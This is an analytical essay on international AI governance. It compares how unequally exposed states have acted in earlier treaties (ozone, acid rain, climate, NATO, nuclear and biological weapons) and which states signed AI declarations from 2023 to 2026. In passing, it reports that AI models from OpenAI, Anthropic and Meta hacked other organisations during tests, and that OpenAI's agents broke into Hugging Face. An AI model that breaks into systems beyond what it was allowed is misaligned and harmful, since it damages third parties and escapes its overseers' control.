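Polls mostly find that people in countries with old computers and weak health services are among the least worried about AI, even though they are more exposed to its risks. One reason is that many people in poorer countries know little about AI. In Pew's survey, a median of 28% in middle-income countries had heard nothing about it, compared with 9% in high-income countries. People in poorer countries may be unaware of their exposure, as West Germans were before they learned about the damage to their forests.

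Fear of unemployment fits the claim better. A median of 55% of people in high-income countries expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 36% in middle-income countries. An office worker in Sydney may well be more exposed to this harm than a farmer in Kenya. But a government can respond to unemployment with retraining or welfare payments, without an agreement with other countries on frontier models.

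The poorest countries are the hardest to judge. Pew's comparison includes no low-income countries. Gallup found Afghanistan and Malawi among the least optimistic, which would support the claim, but it asked these questions only of people who had heard of AI. In Malawi that was 12% of the sample, or roughly 120 people. Afghans might also be pessimistic about the future in general.

Dependence on AI also makes a country more exposed, because a country that relies on a technology suffers more when it fails. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, compared with 58% worldwide. India and Nigeria also ranked highest for trust in AI.

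On this evidence, public concern is a poor guide to a country's exposure. Testing this properly would require asking people about cyberattacks, pandemics and loss of control separately, and comparing their answers with each country's defences.

### Whether concern is rising

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous, which could bring a moratorium on superintelligence closer. They cite American polls from 2023 in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction and 61% thought it posed risks to humanity. In a more recent poll they cite, 64% wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These are single polls with different questions, so they can't show that concern has risen. Two of the paper's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which supplied the 64% figure and has called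 for a prohibition.

Pew Research Center's repeated question is better evidence. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, but most of that increase had happened by 2025, when the share had already reached half. The increase may since have resumed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

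AI has also climbed in rankings of the world's risks. The insurer AXA's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on an Ipsos survey in which 4,345 experts in 62 countries and regions ranked AI and big data first, above climate change. Among the public in 19 countries, AI rose from seventh to second. It rose from tenth to second in a similar ranking by another insurer, Allianz (2026), but that ranking's AI category includes trouble introducing AI and legal liability. A risk can also rise in a ranking because people have become less worried about another one.

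Outside the United States, the trend is weaker and sometimes reversed. Ipsos finds that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023. Stanford HAI reports that from 2022 to 2025, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Britain.

Comparisons within countries make it doubtful that poorer countries will become more worried as they learn about AI. Poushter and colleagues report that in 2025, 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. However, Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) finds that in about half the countries surveyed, better-informed people were more likely to expect AI to cause job losses.

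Even a clear rise in concern would not be enough to support Roussel and colleagues' argument. Their model compares the harm from a catastrophe with the value of winning, and news of a more powerful AI system can raise estimates of both. A government that doubled both estimates would be no closer to pausing.

### From public worry to government policy

The American public is among the most worried in these polls, but the US government promotes rapid AI development. One explanation is that many Americans want their country to lead. In Pew's June survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important that the United States be the world leader in developing AI. Some of these people presumably also worry about AI.

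Opinion also differs by party. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, and Pew Research Center found that Republicans cared more about leading, by 54% to 34%. A Republican president therefore hears less demand for restraint from supporters than from the public as a whole. Roussel and colleagues list elections among the factors their model leaves out. A ruling party may prefer a policy that helps it stay in power to one that serves the country over decades.

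A government can also be more worried about AI than its public. In Cave's report on the Gallup poll, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, the AI risk researcher Husan Chahal says that many Asian governments treat AI mainly as a tool for economic development, and that they may still be concerned about catastrophic risks but give them less prominence in policy. The Chinese public's optimism is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would approach a treaty.

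The beliefs of ministers, diplomats, security officials and company executives bear most directly on negotiation. Saeri and colleagues recruited people from government and industry but report the panel's answers only in aggregate, so readers cannot tell whether American and Chinese officials disagree about loss of control, or whether a developer's staff are more worried than its directors.

Public opinion could still affect who can lead an agreement. Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) covers 12 mostly middle-income countries, where a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI effectively, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union. In a different set of 25 countries a year earlier, people tended to trust the European Union most and China least. Rules written only by the United States and the European Union might therefore have difficulty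 winning public support in some of the countries they would protect.

None of these polls measures how much people would give up for safety. Someone who wants superintelligence delayed until it is safe has not agreed to slower economic growth, more expensive AI services or a Chinese lead. Ipsos asked people to weigh AI's benefits against its environmental harm, and 49% thought the benefits were greater while 39% disagreed, but that question did not specify what they would have to give up. A more useful survey would describe a specific pause, what the respondent's country would lose by it and whether rivals would pause too. It could then vary the loss and the rivals' behaviour to find the point at which support disappears. Even then, respondents would give up less by answering than players give up by paying in the collective-risk game.

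## Earlier agreements among unequally exposed states

Earlier agreements are better evidence than surveys of what unequally exposed states will give up for safety, because governments that sign a treaty may have to close factories or admit inspectors, while people who answer a survey give up nothing. The best-known agreements deal with pollution, military defence and weapons of mass destruction.

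### The ozone layer

CFCs are gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Fair-skinned people far from the equator faced the greatest risk of skin cancer, and many of them lived in the rich countries that had released most of the CFCs. China and India expected to need huge numbers of refrigerators and did not want to pay more for them.

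In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and use of CFCs by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban. Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American company DuPont, had nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. It resisted regulation for years, then supported global limits in 1986. The discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and the threat of strict American rules influenced this decision, but *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that profit did too. US producers had lost about 20% of the world market after an earlier American ban on CFCs in spray cans, while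 their European rivals went on selling. By 1986, DuPont made little money from CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were still available, so DuPont needed government limits to create a market for them.

European governments had commercial interests to protect as well. They proposed limiting only production, and their companies exported about 40% of what they produced. Europe could therefore have met its target by exporting less, without a shortage at home, according to an account from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

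Many commentators say that the Montreal Protocol was easy because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals already existed. Dugoua (2023) tested this in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and comparing them with those on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and their number was not growing. The treaty increased patents by about 400% and articles by about 500%, or by 135% and 180% according to a second method. Patents rose gradually, whereas companies that had been holding back finished substitutes would probably have filed many patents at once.

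Chemists had known about the substitutes for decades, but companies still had to find out whether they were poisonous and adapt them to many kinds of equipment. DuPont knew which substitutes to study but had stopped its research in the early 1980s because they cost too much. The treaty made that research worthwhile.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply. *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, from the Stimson Center, quotes a description of their obligations as "binding, time-targeted, and measurable commitments". From 1990 a Multilateral Fund helped pay for their switch away from CFCs, and China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed to the fund. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with non-members and threatened to stop buying products that non-members made with CFCs. A trade ban can make countries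 join because it also hurts those that were never members, unlike the penalty for leaving in the coalition models.

The protocol has lasted, and governments extended it in 2016 with the Kigali Amendment, which covers HFCs, gases that replaced CFCs and are harmless to ozone but warm the climate. Of the protocol's 198 parties, 176 have ratified the amendment, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

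Funding for this unusually successful treaty has been harder to sustain. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The fund had a record $965 million for the previous three years. The agreed amount is about half of what the treaty's own experts think developing countries now need, which UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, recorded as between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion.

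### Acid rain in Europe

Sulphur from power stations can travel hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid rain. In the 1970s, Norway and Sweden were losing the fish in their lakes, largely because of sulphur from abroad. Britain, which was upwind, would have had to pay for filters on its power stations, while much of the benefit would have gone to Scandinavia.

In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention that set no targets but supported a network of monitoring stations. Scientists used the network to estimate how much of each country's sulphur fell on each of the others, so an upwind government could no longer plausibly deny its part in the damage. In 1985, 21 countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. Britain and Poland refused to sign.

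The emitters that joined had various reasons. West Germany had discovered damage to its own forests. The Soviet Union could meet the target by reducing only the sulphur that crossed its borders, so it could concentrate on its western regions. In 1988 Britain accepted a 60% cut for its large power stations under European Community rules. Those rules were part of a much larger relationship that Britain wanted to keep. In 1994 Britain signed a new protocol with a different target for each country, based partly on how much acid the land downwind could tolerate. By then British electricity companies were replacing coal with cheap natural gas for commercial reasons.

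Sulphur emissions in Europe have fallen by more than 80% since 1980, and the agreements have lasted. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the agreements caused, because West Germany and Britain both had other reasons to act. Scandinavia got cleaner air without paying Britain for it, but had to wait until Britain's costs of cutting emissions fell and its neighbours put pressure on it. States exposed to AI risks may not be able to wait as long as Scandinavia did.

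### Climate change

Small island states are among the countries most exposed to climate change, but together they produce less than 1% of the world's emissions, so they have almost no emissions of their own to cut. A middle power that wants safer AI but has no frontier developer is in a similar position.

Small island states have had more success in shaping the wording of climate agreements than in obtaining money. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed that industrial countries finance an insurance scheme against rising seas. The islands helped get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement of 2015, but governments stated in an accompanying decision that the article on "loss and damage" gave no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 governments agreed to set up a loss-and-damage fund. Contributions are voluntary, and rich countries pledged about $700 million at the 2023 summit,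 whereas estimates of developing countries' losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Vanuatu also led a campaign to bring the question before the International Court of Justice. In 2025 the court advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate and may owe reparations if they breach it. The opinion isn't binding, but it challenges the assumption that states are free to impose risks on their neighbours until someone pays them to stop. The United States, historically the largest emitter, has left the Paris Agreement twice.

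Economists usually explain weak climate policy by free-riding. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, derived a prediction that could show whether they are right. Suppose that each government counts only the harm to its own people. It should then set a carbon price (a charge for each tonne of carbon dioxide) of

carbon price = population × benefit to one person of cutting one more tonne.

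Everyone benefits from the same emissions cut, so if countries differ only in size, their carbon prices should be proportional to their populations. The United States has about 33 times as many people as Sweden and should have a carbon price about 33 times as high. Allowing countries to form a coalition strengthens the prediction, because at most two join and the largest is always one of them.

The actual carbon prices in 2020 were $0.73 in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden, the reverse of the predicted order. Across 195 countries, the carbon price was $0.22 lower for each additional percentage point of the world's population that a country had, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.49). Schmidt and colleagues found no effect of size among European countries either, or among the 40 countries in their data that had a carbon price, even after they allowed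 for income, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

The test measures only carbon prices, so a government that relies on subsidies or fuel standards can score close to zero. Members of the European Union also share a carbon market, so they don't set their prices entirely independently, although Sweden has had its own carbon tax since 1991. The result is evidence against the idea that governments consider only the damage to their own countries, but it doesn't show that none of them free-ride.

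Schmidt and colleagues suggest other causes, including lobbying and fear of losing industry to competitors. They cite a survey in which climate experts rated opposition from special interests the most important obstacle and mentioned free-riding much less often. If AI is similar, having more people to protect won't necessarily make a leading power do more for safety, and resistance from its own developers could matter more than what other countries do.

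### NATO

NATO's members promise to contribute to a common defence, and their budgets show whether the most threatened members contribute the most. Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Both attacks alarmed the whole alliance, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland border Russia, while Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain are far from it. The table gives defence spending as a percentage of GDP.

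| Member | 2014 | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.37 | 5.11 |
| Latvia | 0.97 | 2.16 | 3.36 | 4.92 |
| Lithuania | 0.88 | 1.95 | 3.09 | 5.33 |
| Poland | 1.86 | 2.19 | 3.79 | 4.68 |
| Belgium | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 2 to 3 |
| Italy | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 2 to 3 |
| Portugal | 1.31 | 1.52 | 1.58 | 2 to 3 |
| Spain | 0.92 | 1.02 | 1.43 | 2 to 3 |

The figures up to 2024 come from NATO (2025), and the 2026 estimates from *Defence Spending* (2026) by ICDS, an Estonian research institute. Between 2021 and 2024, the four members next to Russia raised their spending by an average of 1.3 percentage points, and the four distant members by 0.2. *Geography, alliances, and European military spending after 2014 and 2022* finds the same pattern across Europe. Distance from Russia was the most reliable predictor of how much a country raised its spending after each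 attack, though many more countries raised theirs after 2022 than after 2014.

Countries nearer Russia seem to fear it more, although distance is a better measure of exposure than of fear. In a poll of nine European Union countries in late 2025, 77% of Poles saw a high risk of war with Russia, while 65% of Italians thought the risk was low or nonexistent, according to Particle News' *New EU poll finds majority see high risk of war with Russia*. Haas et al. found that perceptions of the Russian threat rose widely after 2022 and became more alike, but that large differences remained.

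In 2025 the four distant members, Portugal, Spain, Italy and Belgium, finally planned to raise their defence spending to either 2.00% or 2.01% of GDP. The Russian threat is unlikely to have justified the same share of GDP in all four countries. More likely, they were aiming for the 2% target that NATO members had set in 2014, and the United States was pressing them hard to meet it. American officials have kept up the pressure. CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US defence secretary said American payments to NATO would depend on whether other members met their targets.

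Some members don't fit the pattern. Greece is far from Russia but will spend 3.65% in 2026, largely because it has long armed itself against Turkey, another NATO member. Norway borders Russia but spent less than 2% until 2024. Threat perception seems to explain which countries acted first and went furthest, while a common target and American pressure explain much of what the others did.

NATO members also free-ride to some extent, as Olson and Zeckhauser's theory of alliances predicts. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* (Kuokštytė and Kuokštis, 2024) estimates that if all of a member's allies permanently raised their spending by 1%, that member would cut its own by 0.21% to 0.31% over 15 years. The data end in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. From 2022 to 2025, European members and Canada together raised their spending by 54% after inflation,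 so shared fear can evidently outweigh the incentive to free-ride.

NATO has lasted since 1949, though its members have not always had equal obligations. When they adopted a target of spending 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, Spain negotiated an exemption. Lithuania, which is more exposed to Russia than Spain is, can protect itself by buying more weapons. A country that fears AI can also improve its own defences, but its spending at home will not make a foreign developer more careful.

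### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons and bars every other member from having any. In exchange, the other members get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in the members that are barred from having the weapons.

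A nuclear war would have endangered everyone, and the superpowers would have been the first targets. But the states without nuclear weapons made most of the sacrifices that restraint required. Civilian technology helped persuade them, but each also gained if its neighbours stayed unarmed, and American weapons protected many US allies. In *Do Allies Really Free Ride*, Lanoszka argues that European allies struck a bargain with the United States not to acquire nuclear weapons, and that what looks like free-riding in NATO today is a result of that bargain. On this view, low European defence budgets were partly a side payment for nuclear restraint.

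In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency sought stronger inspection powers. The five nuclear states recognised by the treaty have not disarmed. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) still sees the treaty and its inspections as a model for AI, because their designers meant them for rivals as well as friends.

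A similar AI treaty would allow the United States and China to keep their frontier models and ask everyone else to stay out of the race in return for access. This might be worth having, since each additional developer could be careless. But it would do nothing about existing developers. The exposed states would be promising restraint, though they mainly want the leading powers to show it.

### Biological weapons

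The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons for all its members but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built an enormous programme to develop them.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials said that the inspections would not catch cheats and could reveal trade secrets and research on biological defence. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry, so it would have borne much of the burden of inspection. It had little to gain in return because it was better prepared for an outbreak than most countries.

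The American objection had some merit. Laboratories use much of the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and staff can clean up before an inspection. But inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a 32% chance of timely detection was enough. Ryan concludes from the failure that governments should start work on verification early. That seems right, but an early start won't help if the state with the most to hide still prefers no inspections.

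### Failures that leave no treaty behind

The biological weapons protocol is an unusual failure because its negotiators produced a draft that people still discuss. Most failures are easier to forget, and talks that never started leave no record, so a list of famous treaties makes cooperation look easier than it is. Such a list probably also overrepresents easier problems, since Barrett's theory implies that treaties form where the costs of cooperating are low. Dugoua partly disagrees, and argues that the Montreal Protocol formed because governments expected low costs, and that the protocol then lowered those costs itself.

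The failed attempt to control atomic energy after the Second World War may resemble the case of AI more closely than any of the successful agreements do. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and objected to the proposed inspections. Neither side would concede first, and an arms race followed.

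### What AI has in common with the treaty cases

The table compares frontier AI with the five problems that called for restraint. It omits NATO because NATO's members promise to spend more, not to refrain from something.

| | Few producers | Substitutes | Breaches visible from outside | Pace of change | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes | Yes, after more research | Mostly | Slow | Low |
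| Acid rain | No | Yes | Mostly | Slow | Low |
| Climate | No | Increasingly | Mostly | Slow | Moderate |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Partly, through allies' protection | Partly | Slow | Very high |
| Biological weapons | No | Yes, other weapons | Rarely | Moderate | Doubtful |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | Few | Partly | Fast | High |

The most encouraging similarity between CFCs and AI is the small number of producers. A handful of companies made most CFCs, and a treaty became much easier to reach once the largest, DuPont, began to support one. DuPont did so after rules at home had put it at a disadvantage abroad, and when it had a more expensive substitute to sell. Strict national rules could likewise make AI developers want the same rules for their foreign rivals, but a safer model would also have to earn more than a riskier one, which is far from certain. The number of AI developers could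 also grow, especially if powerful models become cheap to build or copy.

Substitutes are a bigger problem. People who bought refrigerators didn't care which gas kept their food cold, whereas the capabilities that buyers want from a frontier model can also make it dangerous. Substitutes are easier to imagine for narrower dangers. For example, a model might be good at medicine but lack the knowledge needed to build a pathogen. Dugoua's findings suggest that even a modest rule could encourage research on such models, as long as developers believe governments will enforce it and tighten it later.

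Scientists can detect banned gases in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported an undeclared rise in emissions of one CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. KT Press reports that atmospheric measurements of HFC-23 today also differ from what countries declare. Outsiders can spot a large data centre from its size and electricity use, but they can't see what its chips are computing. AI lies somewhere between nuclear and biological weapons in how easily outsiders can monitor it. Inspectors can count chips, as they can uranium, but a finished model is as easy to hide as a culture of bacteria.

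The ozone negotiators also had time, because CFCs did not change during the thirteen years between the first scientific warning and the treaty. An AI treaty that took as long would describe systems that nobody used any more. The Montreal Protocol lets its members speed up the phase-out of gases already on its list without ratifying a new treaty. To keep up with new systems, an AI agreement could similarly let a technical body or a vote of members revise its limits.

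Military value is probably the hardest difference to overcome. Armies did not need CFCs to win wars. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that germs were of much military use. The five nuclear powers, however, kept the nuclear weapons on which they thought their security depended. No leading power in these cases gave up a technology it considered decisive in war. If the United States and China consider frontier AI decisive in war, they are more likely to accept limits on particular dangers, such as help with making pathogens, than a general halt.

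## What groups of states have signed on AI since 2023

Governments have signed at least eight joint texts on AI safety or AI supply chains since 2023. None includes the inspections or trade restrictions that helped some earlier treaties work. The lists of signatories still show which governments will ask for restraint in public.

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to identify shared risks and cooperate on research, but the declaration did not require any government to change how its developers worked.

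In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. A larger group of 27 countries and the European Union said they would work towards common thresholds, the levels of risk at which a model becomes too dangerous without extra safeguards. China attended but did not sign the statement on thresholds.

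The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about issues other than safety, and the priorities in its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* include wider access to AI, jobs and energy use (Prime Minister's Office, Canada, 2025). On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there (copy of the statement at Digital Watch, 2025).

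About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the statement in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain thought it did not go far enough on national security, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI palpable* (2025). The American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation at the summit. The two governments had quite different reasons for refusing, so a missing signature doesn't necessarily mean a government is unconcerned.

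More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. It was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, and its commitments were voluntary. The number of signatories has grown as the declarations have focused less on AI's dangers, though this growth is partly because Britain invited only a small group to the 2023 summit at Bletchley.

### The Finnish and Norwegian call

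States turned back to the dangers of AI after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. On 21 September, at the UN General Assembly, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal for control of frontier AI models. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

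The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

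Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). That agency can inspect nuclear sites because states agreed to let it in, but nobody has agreed to give the proposed institution similar access. The call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also has no timetable or penalty.

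In most of the call, the signatories ask others to act, as one would expect from states that want an agreement but have no frontier developer of their own to restrain. They could still have promised more, such as keeping untested models off their own markets. They also say that countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. That access could work as a side payment to poorer states, but it comes with no money.

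President Trump responded a day after the launch, telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed either.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, researchers and company executives, many of them by video. Six states signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

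This text is more specific than the September call, and it gives the states duties of their own. According to ABC Color, they plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. The states and developers promised a common framework for evaluating models, covering cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. Non-sensitive results will go into a public repository in a standard format. The signatories also promised better early warning of serious incidents and will study whether to set up a dedicated international mechanism for cooperation.

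The governments also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. This could be the most important part of the text for exposed states, because a developer that is liable for harm abroad has a weaker claim to be paid for restraint. But the signatories promised only to clarify the rules, and the governments of the largest developers did not make that promise.

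Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or system of sanctions. Independent evaluation would partly verify what developers do, but there is no comparable check on the states.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025, a coalition with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy that AI depends on, according to VOA (2026). At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, 35 countries signed its Declaration on AI Opportunity, according to The National.

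The signatories committed to policies that favour growth, reliable supply chains and investment in AI infrastructure. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also announced $50 million of American aid for PaxPass, a system for speeding trusted shipments through Panama, according to ANI's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. Neither of the year's calls for AI safety came with comparable funding.

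On 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, printed in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The signatories agree to protect sensitive technology, defined as technology whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a significant advantage, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and data networks. The declaration refers to AI as "super intelligence", a term that some participants use to mean artificial intelligence, according to a footnote.

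The ten governments resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on security and resilience. The text sets no deadlines and requires no inspections, penalties or model testing. It would help prevent the theft of a dangerous model, which matters for biological misuse, but would do little about a model that escaped its developer's control.

China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. The United States was meanwhile preparing to discuss AI incidents directly with China, so it was still open to some cooperation on safety.

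### Who signed what

The table covers 17 of the states involved. The second column shows membership in Pax Silica because The National names the group's members but not all 35 signatories of the June declaration.

| State | Bletchley, 2023 | Named as Pax Silica member, June 2026 | Finnish-Norwegian call, September | Paris Call, November | San Francisco, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Attended only | Yes |
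| China | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Britain, Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Attended only | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Canada | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not on 15 November |
| Finland, Norway | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not on 15 November |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
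| Bahrain | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | No | Attended only | No |

Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as a supporter of the Paris Call, but the French presidency's list in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* omits it. According to A News, Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week later.

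Of the states that signed the San Francisco Declaration on its first day, only Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also signed the September call, and none signed the Paris Call. This small overlap might suggest two rival camps, one worried about uncontrolled AI and the other about China.

Finland and Norway, which started the September call, both belong to Pax Silica, as do six of the call's other signatories. A government may fear both uncontrolled AI and dependence on Chinese suppliers, and so far it has been able to sign texts on each without choosing between them. It could have to choose if a safety agreement required Pax Silica's members to share inspections or technology with China.

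### Whether exposed states sign more

None of the 20 countries that signed the September call has a leading frontier developer, although some have smaller ones, such as Cohere in Canada. The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, did not sign. This fits the classification of states from the environmental treaties, in which states with less to lose from restraint push for it.

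The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because about nine in ten UN members had not signed either. If 20 of the 193 members had signed at random, there would have been an 80% chance that neither the United States nor China signed. Trump's speech is better evidence of the American position than the missing signature. The low number of signatories also means that having no frontier developer is far from enough to make a government sign.

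The signatories are not the most exposed states. Fifteen of the 20 are high-income countries, and none is among the world's poorest, where computers and health services are weakest. Sierra Leone, one of the poorest, took part in the Paris meeting but did not sign. In opinion polls, people in rich countries are also the most worried, so signing seems to follow perceived threat more closely than exposure. But rich countries also have more diplomats who work on AI, and a poor state may have had more urgent business that week.

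Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a reason that does concern exposure. He said the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But this reason applies equally to most countries that did not sign.

### Whether stronger duties shorten the list

The general September text attracted 20 countries and the more specific Paris text only six. But the Paris meeting was much smaller, with leaders of eight foreign countries and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, taking part. The lower count is therefore not good evidence that governments drop out once they have duties of their own.

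Five of these nine visiting governments had already signed the September call, and all five signed again in Paris despite the extra duties. The other four, those of Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United States, signed neither time. If five of the nine had signed at random, the chance of getting exactly those five would have been 1 in 126. A government's existing view of international oversight was a much better guide to whether it would sign than the extra duties were.

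The 15 September signatories that were not at the meeting are harder to interpret. The text stayed open, so they could have joined later. Several of them, including Germany, Spain, Australia and South Africa, signed another declaration in France that autumn, on protecting children from untested AI. UA.News' *UAE and dozens sign AI safety declaration for children* reports that dozens of countries backed it and plan to achieve results by 2045. The popular cause and distant date probably helped, and these states can't have been very reluctant to sign something led by France.

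The September call and the Paris Call are not binding, so they do not show whether states would accept binding terms. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is better evidence, because it binds the states that ratify it. Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, signed it the day it opened in September 2024, so a binding text can attract a leading power. But the convention exempts national security, where a leading power would give up the most by accepting restraint, and the American government that signed it left office four months later.

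### Alliances, industry and cheap signatures

Close ties to the organisers seem to have mattered more than alliance with the United States in determining which countries signed in September. Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed, compared with 14 of the other 185 UN members, or about 8%. Neighbours that are used to working together are easier to recruit, regardless of how exposed they are to AI risks. Alliance with the United States does not explain the list, since 11 of the 20 signatories belong to NATO and the American position did not stop them from signing.

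Industry better explains which countries joined the United States in San Francisco. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues that the United States chose Pax Silica's members for what they could contribute. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money. All nine countries that joined in San Francisco are on the Atlantic Council's list of useful partners. The Netherlands, home of the chip equipment maker ASML, at first stayed out despite American requests, but by June The National counted it as a member.

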